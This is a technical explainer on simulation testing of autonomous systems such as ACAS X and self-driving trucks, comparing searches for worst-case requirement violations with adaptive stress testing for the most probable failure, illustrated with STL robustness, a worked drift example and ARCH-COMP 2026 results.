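# Most probable failures and worst-case violations in simulation testing of autonomous systems

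## The two searches and the questions they answer

Simulation testing runs an autonomous system, such as the computer that steers a truck or warns a pilot of nearby traffic, inside a software model of its surroundings to find conditions under which it fails. Engineers use it when testing on a real road or in real airspace would endanger people, and when the system rarely fails by chance. A search program varies the simulated wind, the sensor errors or the movements of other traffic, records what the system does, and uses the outcome to choose the next variation.

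Engineers search for failures in two main ways. One search looks for the run that violates a written requirement by the widest margin. The other looks for the failure most likely in operation, given assumptions about how often each gust, error or manoeuvre occurs. Both produce a failure that can be replayed, and the replays look alike, so it is easy to forget that the two searches answer different questions.

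### Inside one simulated test

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual setup. The system under test is the controller whose failures engineers want to find. It receives observations from a simulated environment and returns actions. A search program, which the survey calls the adversary, perturbs the environment through disturbances, which are anything in the simulation that the search can choose. An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, weather and the behaviour of other road users as examples. At each time step, the search picks a disturbance, the system reacts, and the simulator computes the next state. This repeats until the system fails or time runs out.

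*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that monitors nearby aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb or descend when a collision threatens. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototype as compiled software, a black box that the testers could run but not look inside. In the simulator, two aircraft approach each other, each carrying its own copy of ACAS X. When the pilots are not obeying an instruction, the search chooses each pilot's acceleration, climb rate and turn rate. The simulator updates once a second for at most 50 steps, so the search chooses up to 300 numbers per encounter.

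The testers also need a requirement that a computer can check. For this one, the two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Engineers often write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time. In STL the collision requirement reads

□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

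where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet, □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

In one of the runs that Lee and colleagues found, ACAS X instructed the first pilot to climb. The simulated pilot took five seconds to respond. During that time the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft, towards it. ACAS X later reversed its instruction, but the pilot's reaction time used up the margin again, and the requirement failed 36 seconds into the encounter. The sequence of pilot commands behind this run is a counterexample, meaning a sequence of disturbances that makes the system break its requirement. It is hard to say which component was at fault, because the first instruction was reasonable when ACAS X issued it and aviation rules assume a five-second delay, so testers have to search the system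 and its environment together.

Since the system and the rules of the environment stay the same from run to run, the disturbances alone determine what happens. Corso and colleagues write this as s = f(x), where x is the sequence of disturbances, s is the sequence of states, and f is the simulator with the system inside it. A search only needs to supply x and observe s, without knowing how f works.

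### The three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide the work into three tasks. Below, ψ is the set of state sequences that satisfy the requirement, so f(x) ∉ ψ means the run fails, and p(x) scores how likely the disturbances in x are.

- Falsification: find any x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis: find the x that maximizes p(x), subject to f(x) ∉ ψ.
- Failure probability estimation: compute P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}].

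In the last formula, 1{…} equals 1 when the run fails and 0 when it does not, and E averages over disturbances drawn from p. P_fail is therefore the long-run share of simulated runs that fail under realistic disturbances.

Falsification is the only one of the three that doesn't use p, and it requires only finding some failure. In practice, most falsification programs minimize robustness, a number that is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when it violates it. A program that keeps minimizing below zero ends up with the worst violation it can find, which is more than the definition requires. Lee and colleagues contrast existing falsification programs, which look for the failure with the lowest robustness, with their own, which looks for the most likely one. Their method ignores how bad a failure is, so two aircraft that pass 90 feet apart count the same as two that collide.

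No search of this kind proves that a system is safe. When a search finds no failure, Lee and colleagues note, the tester cannot tell whether no failure was reachable or the program missed one. Formal verification attempts to prove safety by reasoning about a mathematical model of the system, but it requires such a model and is difficult to apply to large systems.

The obvious alternative to a guided search is to draw disturbances at random until a failure occurs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on a commercial self-driving truck system. In their simulation, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. They ran 2,000 random runs in 26 hours and got no collisions, a result that still allows a failure probability of up to about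 0.15 percent at 95 percent confidence. They then trained a search program on 1,000 runs, after which it caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 further runs. By comparison, a simple textbook driver model crashed in 40 percent of its random runs.

### Where the two searches came from

Robustness comes from temporal logic, the branch of logic that deals with statements about time. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, argued that a yes-or-no verdict discards information. They took the requirement that a signal which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units, and plotted two signals that meet it, one comfortably and the other so narrowly that a little added noise makes it fail. So they measured how much perturbation a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes, and testers' current notion of robustness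 comes from that measure.

In 2010 Donzé and Maler applied the idea to STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. They raised the same objection with a simpler example. If the requirement is x ≤ c, a yes-or-no check treats a value just above c the same as one far above it. They also proposed using robustness to guide simulations. This is useful to a search program because a run that only just meets the requirement is a better place to look next than one that meets it easily, and a yes-or-no check gives the same result for both.

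The search for the most probable failure started with aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) presented a method that looks for the most likely path to a near mid-air collision and requires only a simulator and control over its randomness. It was better than random sampling both at finding these events and at finding likely ones. Methods that search for the most likely failure with tree search or reinforcement learning are still called adaptive stress testing (AST). *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted AST to cars, and Warner and colleagues describe their truck study as its first use on a commercial driving system. The two lines of work have since moved closer together. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers falsification and failure probability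 estimation within one framework.

### Possible disturbances and probable ones

Lee and colleagues argue that in many domains a search can almost always reach some failure, so they weighted failures by likelihood. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane too late for any controller to avoid the crash. A search program that can move that car freely will eventually find the swerve, but the engineer will learn nothing about the controller from it.

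One remedy is to forbid the swerve by restricting the input set, the ranges and rules that limit which disturbances a search may choose. An input set might allow gusts up to 15 metres per second or require other drivers to stay in their lanes. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), which tests a ship's collision-avoidance system against other vessels, defines falsification purely in these terms. It specifies a set of allowed parameter values and a set of allowed inputs, and a counterexample is any combination from the two that breaks the requirement. But real drivers do sometimes swerve, and a tester who rules out every swerve also rules out the moderate ones that a good controller ought to survive. Wherever the tester draws the line, a swerve just inside it is allowed as freely as ordinary driving.

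A disturbance model is a probability distribution that specifies how likely each disturbance is, whereas an input set specifies only which disturbances are allowed. Under a disturbance model, a violent swerve can be possible but very unlikely. Corso and colleagues name two sources for such a model, expert knowledge and data. For the ACAS X tests, Lee and colleagues took their disturbance model from a statistical model of aircraft movements that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar records of the entire US airspace.

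For their truck, Warner and colleagues modeled the largest errors that a sensor meeting its specification should make, because measuring real sensor noise is expensive and the result holds for only one hardware configuration. These errors are normally distributed with mean zero, and their standard deviation along the road is 1 plus 0.02 times the distance to the other vehicle. "Likely" in their results therefore means likely for a sensor that only just meets its specification. A better sensor would produce such errors less often.

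An input set specifies which disturbances the search may consider, but not how likely each one is. It is therefore different from a uniform disturbance model. Under a uniform distribution over gusts from −4 to 4, for example, a gust of 3.9 is as likely as no gust at all. An input set can still be needed alongside a disturbance model, because a normal distribution gives every gust a positive density, and the input set can exclude the unrealistic ones.

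### Densities and logarithms

The score p(x) is usually a probability density, which is easy to misread as a probability. Gusts vary continuously, so the probability of a gust of exactly 1.3 metres per second, or any other exact speed, is zero. The model instead gives probability per unit of the variable. For a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.054 at 2. Multiplying each density by a small width gives an approximate probability, so a draw lands within 0.01 of 0 about 0.8 percent of the time and within 0.01 of 2 about 0.1 percent of the time. The ratio of the densities, roughly 7.4, is more useful than either density alone because it does not depend on the units. If the variable is a length and the engineer switches from metres to centimetres, every density shrinks by a factor of 100 but the ratio does not change.

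A run has many disturbances, and its density is the product of the densities at each step:

p(x) = p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

Here p(xₜ | sₜ) is the density of the disturbance at step t given the state at that step, and the formula assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent once the state is known. Products like this get very small. Lee and colleagues computed a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the encounter in which the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay. They call this figure an unnormalized measure of likelihood, useful for ranking one run against another, so it should not be read as the probability of the encounter.

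Even ranking failures by density needs care when runs differ in length. Another of Lee and colleagues' near-collisions, 48 seconds into its encounter, has a density of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, about twelve times higher. This doesn't establish that the longer encounter is more likely, because the encounters started from different positions and the two densities cover different numbers of disturbances, so a change of units would alter their ratio. Lee and colleagues judged the longer one operationally very unlikely.

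Programs avoid multiplying these numbers at all. They add logarithms:

ln p(x) = ln p(x₁ | s₁) + ln p(x₂ | s₂) + … + ln p(xₙ | sₙ)

The logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so the run with the highest sum of log densities also has the highest product of densities. The sum is much easier for a computer to handle. In Warner and colleagues' truck tests, the collisions that AST found had an average log density of about −2,870, which corresponds to a density with more than 1,200 zeros after the decimal point. Double-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻³²³ to zero, so a program that multiplied densities would assign zero to all of these collisions and could not rank them. Sums also suit reinforcement learning, which maximizes the total of the rewards collected at each step.

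### The drift example

A problem with only two disturbances is small enough to work through by hand. An aircraft is flying near an obstacle. A gust pushes it a metres towards the obstacle, and a position sensor error pushes it another b metres. Negative values mean a push away from the obstacle. The input set allows a and b to each be anywhere between −4 and 4. The aircraft's drift towards the obstacle is a + b, and the requirement is that the drift stays below 4 metres.

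The software also has a fault that nobody knows about. When a and b are both below −3.5, the controller mishandles the situation and the aircraft drifts 10 metres towards the obstacle. So the simulator computes

drift(a, b) = 10 if a < −3.5 and b < −3.5, and a + b otherwise.

The disturbance model makes a and b independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying their densities gives

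p(a, b) = (1 / 2π) × e^(−(a² + b²)/2), and so ln p(a, b) ≈ −1.84 − (a² + b²)/2.

In still air with a perfect sensor, a and b are both 0 and the log density is −1.84. With a gust of 1 metre and a sensor error of 1 metre, the aircraft drifts 2 metres, which the requirement allows, and the log density drops to −2.84. The calm run's density is about 2.7 times as high. Limiting the inputs to between −4 and 4 hardly affects the model, because a normal variable with standard deviation 1 falls outside that range only about six times in 100,000.

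In the notation of the three tasks, x is the pair (a, b) and f is the drift function. A tester who treats the aircraft as a black box has no access to the formula for f, but can choose a and b, run the simulator and read off the drift.

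## Searching for the lowest robustness

Most falsification programs search for failures by reducing robustness from run to run. The tester supplies the requirement and the input set, and both can affect the outcome as much as the choice of program.

### Turning a run into a number

An STL requirement starts from comparisons such as speed < 120 and joins them with "not", "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". Robustness has one rule for each. With ρ(A, t) for the robustness of a requirement A at time t, the rules are:

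- Comparison: the margin. For speed < 120 it is 120 − speed(t).
- Not: ρ(¬A, t) = −ρ(A, t).
- And: ρ(A ∧ B, t) = the smaller of ρ(A, t) and ρ(B, t).
- Or: ρ(A ∨ B, t) = the larger of ρ(A, t) and ρ(B, t).
- Always: ρ(□[a,b] A, t) = the smallest value of ρ(A, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b.
- Eventually: ρ(◇[a,b] A, t) = the largest value of ρ(A, t′) over the same window.

The robustness of a run is the requirement's robustness value at time 0. "And" takes the smaller of its two parts' values, because violating either part violates the whole requirement. "Always" takes the smallest value over its time window for the same reason. A positive result means the run satisfies the requirement, a negative result means it violates it, and a result of exactly zero is inconclusive.

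Suppose that whenever a car's engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the car must exceed 20 km/h within a second. "If A then B" is the same as "not A, or B", so for the first two seconds the requirement reads

□[0,2] ( ¬(rpm > 4000) ∨ ◇[0,1] (speed > 20) )

Here is a short run, with one sample per second:

| Second | Engine (rpm) | Speed (km/h) | ρ of ¬(rpm > 4000) | ρ of ◇[0,1](speed > 20) | Larger of the two |
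|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 | −8 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 3,500 | 12 | 500 | −3 | 500 |
| 2 | 4,400 | 17 | −400 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3,800 | 26 | | | |

At second 2 the engine is 400 rpm over the threshold, so the engine margin is −400. The speed is 17 km/h at second 2 and 26 km/h at second 3, so the speed margins are −3 and 6. "Eventually" takes the larger of these, 6. "Or" takes the larger of −400 and 6, which is also 6. "Always" takes the smallest of 3,000, 500 and 6, so the robustness of the run is 6. If the car had reached only 18 km/h at second 3, the speed margins would have been −3 and −2, and the robustness −2.

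The robustness of 6 comes entirely from the speed at second 3. Small changes to any other entry in the table would not affect it. This makes robustness easy to compute, but it ignores most of the run.

### Choosing the inputs

An input such as a car's throttle can vary over time in infinitely many ways, so testers set its value at a few moments, called control points, and interpolate between them. This gives the optimizer a finite list of numbers to search over. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example using a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The throttle ranges from 0 to 100 and the brake from 0 to 325. The requirement, known as AT1, is that the speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The paper uses seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake,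 evenly spaced over a 50-second run, so each input is a list of ten numbers.

With full throttle at the first three control points, none afterwards and no braking, the car peaks at 119.6 within the first 20 seconds. The robustness is 0.42, so the requirement narrowly holds. Full throttle at all seven points gets the car to 120.2, a counterexample with a robustness of −0.21. The two inputs differ only from the fourth control point onwards, at 25 seconds, which is five seconds after the requirement stops applying. The fourth point still affects the result because the throttle is interpolated between points, so in the first input it starts to fall after the third point, at 16.7 seconds.

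The tester has to guess how many control points to use. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues write in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* that too many make the space too large to search efficiently. With too few, the search cannot produce the input shapes that some failures depend on. Their tool starts with a coarse set of times and values and refines it if it finds no violation. Extreme input values often break requirements, so Ramezani (2022), in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed a search that tries the extremes of each range first.

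### The search loop

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, write out the standard loop:

1. The optimizer proposes an input from the input set.
2. The simulator runs it and returns the signals.
3. The monitor computes the robustness.
4. If the robustness is negative, the loop stops and returns the input. Otherwise the optimizer uses the result, together with all earlier ones, to propose another input, until the simulation budget runs out.

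The simulator is a black box, so the optimizer has to estimate from past runs which change would lower the robustness. Several general-purpose methods do this. Simulated annealing makes random changes to the current input and occasionally accepts one that raises the robustness. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, keeps a population of inputs and shifts it towards the best of them. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next input. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) uses a random walk that, over the long run, visits inputs with low robustness more often than those with high robustness.

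### Solving the drift example

In the drift example the drift must stay below 4 metres, so the robustness is 4 minus the drift:

ρ(a, b) = −6 if a < −3.5 and b < −3.5, and 4 − a − b otherwise.

In still air with a perfect sensor, at (0, 0), the robustness is 4. Each metre of gust or sensor error lowers it by 1, so an optimizer that follows the steepest slope raises both at the same rate. The robustness reaches zero at (2, 2) and falls to −4 at (4, 4), the corner of the input set. The search ends there because no small change lowers the robustness further.

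The lowest robustness, −6, is in the opposite corner, where the software fault is. The robustness rises steadily from (0, 0) to 11 at (−3.5, −3.5), the highest value in the input set, then drops to −6 one step further towards the fault. An optimizer that follows the slope towards lower robustness will therefore avoid that corner.

Uniform random sampling has no such bias. The ordinary failures, where a + b is at least 4, fill a triangle of area 8 in a square of area 64, so 12.5 percent of draws land there. The fault fills a square with sides of 0.5, so 0.39 percent of draws land there. A tester needs 23 draws for a 95 percent chance of hitting the triangle and 766 for the same chance of hitting the fault. If each simulation takes a second, 766 of them take about 13 minutes.

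Finding the fault gets much harder with more inputs. The fault covers one sixteenth of the range of both a and b. If it depended on four inputs in the same way, it would fill only 1 part in 65,536 of the input space, and 1,500 random runs would have about a 2 percent chance of finding it. Restarting the descent from random points doesn't help much either, because a restart reaches the fault only if its starting point is inside the fault.

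Deshmukh and colleagues describe the same kind of terrain in real models, with plateaus and narrow valleys that appear when the output depends on yes-or-no conditions inside the model. They add random restarts and occasionally accept worse inputs so that the search can escape.

*Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (Ernst and Fejlek, 2024) shows that adding a requirement can make violations harder to find. Ernst and Fejlek ran CMA-ES from 50 random starting points on a requirement that limits how the engine speed of the automatic-transmission car may vary. Only 12 runs found a violation within 2,500 simulations. They then used "and" to combine this requirement with a second one about the car's speed. The counterexamples to the original requirement also violate the combined one, so the problem was no harder in principle, but none of the 50 runs succeeded.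 The second requirement had changed the robustness values that guided the search.

The paper's experiments also included a requirement on the selected gear, which can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Robustness was constant over large regions of the input space, so CMA-ES almost always stopped immediately. The paper's alternative method ignores robustness and searches for outputs that are as varied as possible.

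### Any violation, or the lowest robustness

The standard loop stops at the first negative robustness value, which is enough to show that the system can fail. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) uses a rescaled robustness that is zero for every violation, so its search does not favor severe violations over marginal ones. Abbas and colleagues allow the search to continue past the first violation to the least robust run it can find. If the system never fails, their tool returns the run that came closest to failing. They argue that this helps even after a formal proof that the requirement holds, because it reveals designs with small safety margins.

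A search that stops early returns an input that depends on the optimizer. In the drift example, suppose each step changes an input by 0.3. A steepest descent from (0, 0) stops at (2.1, 2.1), with a robustness of −0.2. An optimizer that increases the gust as far as it can before it touches the sensor error stops at (4, 0.3), with a robustness of −0.3. One engineer would conclude that the aircraft fails when moderate gusts coincide with moderate sensor errors, and another that it fails in extreme gusts even with a nearly perfect sensor. Both are true, but neither describes the aircraft's failures as a whole. Uniform sampling could return any point in the triangle, and once in 33 times its first violation would be in the fault. (The steepest descent stops close to the most likely failure, but only because it started in calm conditions and the two inputs have equal spreads.)

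Continuing the search to the minimum makes the result depend much less on the path, provided that the optimizer finds the minimum. The result still depends on the input set. Descent ended at (4, 4) because the tester had set the limit at 4. With a limit of 6, it would have ended at (6, 6) with a robustness of −8, and the fault would no longer have been the worst failure. The lowest robustness often lies at the edge of the input set, so a casual choice of ranges often decides the worst case.

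### What the number leaves out

Robustness does not measure probability. In the drift example, (2.1, 2.1) and (4, 0.2) both have a robustness of −0.2, but the density under the disturbance model is about 37 times as high at (2.1, 2.1).

Robustness isn't a measure of severity either, although people often read it as one. In the drift example, a robustness of −4 means 4 metres beyond the limit. But for the ACAS X near-collision requirement, the rules above make the robustness at each moment the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100, where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. When two aircraft collide, both separations are 0, so the robustness is −100. It is also −100 when two aircraft are at the same altitude and 400 feet apart, so a search for the lowest robustness would rank the two cases equally.

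Robustness also depends on how the tester writes the requirement. In *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019) point out that two logically equivalent formulas can have different robustness. One of their examples limits the speed to 50 in third gear or lower and to 200 in higher gears. A tester can write this as "low gear and below 50, or high gear and below 200", or as "if low gear then below 50, and if high gear then below 200". For a car in second gear at a speed of 45, the robustness is 1 with the first wording and 5 with the second, because the first includes the distance to the next gear range and the second doesn't. Eddeland and colleagues also tested an additive version of robustness that replaces the minimums and maximums, and found that which version works better depends on the model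 and the requirement.

The search has the most trouble when a requirement combines quantities in different units. Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem and give the example of a requirement that speed exceed 20 km/h whenever the engine runs above 4,000 rpm. The robustness at each moment is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. When the engine is 1,000 rpm below the threshold, the car's speed doesn't affect the robustness unless it is above 1,020 km/h. The optimizer therefore gets feedback on raising the engine speed but none on keeping the car slow, although a violation requires both. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour raises the threshold to 240,000 and makes the problem worse, although the car and the requirement are the same.

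Zhang and colleagues note that replacing the maximum with a sum, or the minimum with a product, doesn't solve the problem of margins in different units, so they don't combine the two margins. They treat the parts of the requirement like slot machines with unknown payouts. The program picks one part, tries to lower its robustness for a while, and measures its progress relative to the values it had seen before. It then runs more of its simulations on the part where it makes more progress. Changing the units made almost no difference to the program's performance.

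ForeSee, a later tool that Zhang and Arcaini also worked on, extends the idea to requirements with many nested parts. It evaluates selected parts as numbers and the others only as true or false, so it never compares a margin in rpm with a margin in km/h. For the engine requirement, it could measure the engine margin and only check whether the speed condition holds. Because the best choice of parts isn't obvious in advance, ForeSee treats the requirement as a tree, with "always" at the root and the comparisons at the ends. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which branches to follow, trying different ones and returning more often to those that have given better results. At the end of a branch, CMA-ES searches for inputs that lower the robustness of the chosen part.

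### The 2026 falsification competition

Researchers compare these tools every year in the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a competition for programs that test or verify systems with both physical and digital parts. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini et al., 2026) gives the results for eight tools. The organizers specify each benchmark's inputs as ranges, without probabilities. For the automatic transmission, the throttle ranges from 0 to 100 and the brake from 0 to 325. The search may apply both at once, regardless of how much a failure under those conditions would matter.

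Each tool gets ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations in a trial. Participants run the tools on their own machines and submit the inputs that broke the requirement. Khandait then reruns the submissions to check that the inputs lie within the allowed ranges, that they break the requirement, and that the reported robustness matches the rerun. This caught several discrepancies. Some throttle values for a fuel-control benchmark appeared to equal the forbidden limit of 61.2 degrees because slightly lower values had been rounded when participants exported them. Some violations from FalCAuN, which checks signals only at discrete moments, disappeared when the validator also checked the signals between those moments.

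The participants either choose how to construct the input signals or use a fixed format, in which the signals are constant between evenly spaced control points and jump at each of them. The table below shows the number of successful trials out of ten in the fixed format, with the average number of simulations per successful trial in brackets. AT51 requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. AT6b requires the speed to stay below 50 for the first eight seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds.

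| Requirement | Uniform random | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0 | 8 (473) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| AT51 | 10 (21) | 10 (34) | 10 (10) | 10 (41) | 10 (36) |
| AT6b | 10 (472) | 10 (252) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |

Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimization, and its results date from 2025. It is at a disadvantage here because it is limited to 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements combined, whereas most of the others are allowed that many for each requirement.

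Random sampling can compete with optimizers on some benchmarks. On AT51 it needed fewer simulations than most of the tools, and on AT6b it succeeded in every trial while several optimizers did not. *Falsification of Hybrid Systems Using Adaptive Probabilistic Search* (2021) had already found that a fully random strategy did as well as the same program guided by robustness, and called for benchmarks that discriminate better. AT1 does discriminate, because only something close to full throttle throughout violates it, and random sampling found no violation in ten trials of 1,500 simulations. On CC4, which constrains the distance between cars in a convoy, random sampling also found no violation, while ForeSee and CRLFal each succeeded in eight trials.

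The input format can matter more than the tool. When the signals were constant between jumps, random sampling found violations of AT51 in all ten trials. In the free format it succeeded once, after 923 simulations. Abrupt jumps in throttle probably cause gear changes that smoother signals don't. Robustness is little help when the requirement is about gears. On AT51, ATheNA, which combines robustness with hints that engineers write by hand, was run with a weight of zero on robustness and relied entirely on hints about where to set the pedals.

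Failing to find a violation is weak evidence that there is none. In the free format, none of the 2026 entries found a violation of the pressure limit for a steam condenser. In 2025, FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, found one in each of its ten trials, after 45 simulations on average.

Part-X, a second search method within Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates what share of the input set breaks the requirement, including inputs that no one simulated. For AT1 in the fixed format, its 95 percent upper bound is 0.056 percent, which fits with the failure of random sampling. For AT6b, its lower bound is 3.4 percent. At that share, random sampling should have needed about 30 simulations on average, but it needed 472, so testers should be careful with these bounds. Even a correct bound would describe a share of the allowed inputs, like the 12.5 percent in the drift example, and not a failure probability.

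### Learning from each step, and from names

Two tools entered the competition for the first time in 2026, and both did well on AT1. One of them, CRLFal, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. An ordinary falsifier gets one robustness value for a whole run, which doesn't show which part of the input helped. CRLFal computes a reward at every step, based on how much the current behaviour contributes to breaking the requirement, and uses it to choose the next piece of input. Its developers limited it to 100 simulations per trial. It broke AT1 in every trial after 31 simulations on average, and AT6b after 53.

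GLLMPro uses the large language model GPT-5 to propose inputs. The prompt includes the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness of the earlier runs. The program rejects malformed, out-of-range or repeated proposals before simulating them. GLLMPro found an input that violated AT1 on the first simulation in all ten trials.

The input names, throttle and brake, help explain this result, because the requirement limits the speed. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested the effect of such names with a similar tool of their own, LLM-Falsifier. When they listed the ten inputs only by number and reported only the robustness, a small language model needed 25 simulations on average to violate AT1 and failed in one of ten trials. After they added the names and the requirement, it succeeded in every trial, after 1.4 simulations on average.

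With a larger language model, LLM-Falsifier outperformed the best 2025 competition entry on most of the 21 requirements tested, but it never found a violation of AT51 in the free format. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute this to the gear signal, which takes only a few discrete values, so the robustness stays at fixed levels. On a neural-network controller for a levitating magnet, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one trial out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten after 39 simulations on average. LLM-Falsifier was limited to 100 simulations and random sampling to 1,500, but the average of 39 suggests that the lower limit was not the main reason for the difference.

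## Searching for the most probable failure

In the drift example, a search for the lowest robustness ends either at the corner (4, 4) or inside the hidden software fault. Reaching either one requires a gust and a sensor error of about 3.5 standard deviations or more in the same run, and the disturbance model produces such a pair in either corner about once in 18 million runs. A tester who trusts the model will want to know about more likely failures. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely one, but it works much like a robustness search until it finds its first failure.

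### The constrained problem and the reward

Lee and colleagues write the task as a constrained maximization over the disturbances in a run:

maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), subject to the run ending in a failure.

Without the constraint, the solution would be the calmest run that the model allows.

The constraint alone gives a search program little to go on, because nearly every run ends safely and all the safe runs look equally useless. AST therefore replaces it with rewards, numbers that the program receives during a run. The program tries to make their sum, called the return, as large as possible. Lee and colleagues use three rewards:

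- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step before the end of the run
- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends safely, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing

A run's return is therefore its log density plus R_E if the run fails, and its log density minus d if the run is safe.

The miss distance d guides AST as robustness guides falsification. If two runs are safe and equally likely, the one with the smaller d has the higher return, so AST looks for failures near it. The tester defines d, and can use the positive robustness of an STL requirement. Corso and colleagues list both miss distance and robustness as measures that can guide a search. Lee and colleagues note that a tester without such a measure can replace −d with a large negative constant, though a good measure can speed up the search greatly.

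After the first failure, a falsification program that keeps searching tries to lower the robustness further. An AST program receives the same reward R_E for every failure, so it can raise its return only by finding a more likely one.

The definition of d needs care. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, test a car that approaches a crosswalk while a pedestrian crosses. The search chooses the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. If no collision occurs, the penalty grows with the distance between car and pedestrian at the end of the run. A run in which the pedestrian passes 10 centimetres from the bumper and ends up 20 metres away therefore scores worse than one in which the pedestrian stays 5 metres from the car throughout. The robustness of an "always" requirement would reverse this order, because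 it depends on the closest approach during the run.

### The likelihood solution of the drift example

The log density in the drift example is −1.84 − (a² + b²)/2, so the most likely failure is the failing point closest to (0, 0). In ordinary failures, a + b is at least 4. For a fixed sum, a² + b² is smallest when a and b are equal, so the most likely ordinary failure is (2, 2), with a log density of −5.84.

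At (4, 4), the corner where the robustness search ended, the log density is −17.84. This is 12 lower than at (2, 2), so the density is e⁻¹² times as high, or about 6 millionths of the density at (2, 2). The most probable runs that trigger the software fault lie just inside (−3.5, −3.5), where the log density is −14.09. The density there is about 3,800 times lower than at (2, 2), so a perfect search for the most probable failure would never return the fault.

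At (2, 2) the aircraft drifts exactly 4 metres, just enough to break the requirement. The robustness there is zero, so a program that stops only at a negative value would return a point slightly further out. Likely failures tend to be marginal like this, because every further metre of drift requires less likely disturbances. The engineer receives a report of a gust and a sensor error of two standard deviations each. The model produces a pair at least that large about once in 1,900 runs.

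### How large the failure reward must be

Whether AST actually returns (2, 2) depends on R_E. Suppose that the gust and the sensor error make up one step, and that the miss distance is the robustness, 4 − a − b. The constant −1.84 is the same for every run, so it can be left out. With R_E = 0, which the definition allows, the returns are:

| Run (a, b) | Outcome | Log density | Miss distance | Return, R_E = 0 | Return, R_E = 10 |
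|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | safe | 0 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| (1, 1) | safe | −1 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| (2, 2) | fails | −4 | | −4 | 6 |
| just inside (−3.5, −3.5) | fails (fault) | −12.25 | | −12.25 | −2.25 |
| (4, 4) | fails | −16 | | −16 | −6 |

With R_E = 0, the run with the highest return is (1, 1), which is safe. Each small increase in gust reduces the miss distance by the same amount, but it lowers the log density more when the gust is already strong. Beyond 1 metre, the loss in log density outweighs the gain from a smaller miss distance, so continuing to a failure would lower the return. The failure at (2, 2) has the highest return only when R_E exceeds 1.

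Lee and colleagues claim that maximizing their reward also solves the constrained problem. The last step of their short derivation replaces the sum of log densities with the product of densities and leaves R_E and d unchanged. This swap doesn't affect which run is best when the formula has no other terms, but it can when there are others. In the drift example with R_E = 0, the best run under the sum of logs is (1, 1). The product of densities never exceeds 0.16, so with the product, moving closer to failure always increases the reward, and the best run is (2, 2).

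The claim holds if the difference between R_E and −d is "sufficiently large", as Lee and colleagues say directly after the derivation, but they give no number. The exact condition is that R_E must exceed the highest value of log density minus d among the safe runs, minus the log density of the most likely failure. In the drift example, this threshold is −3 − (−4) = 1. The tester cannot calculate it in advance because it depends on the failure that the search is supposed to find.

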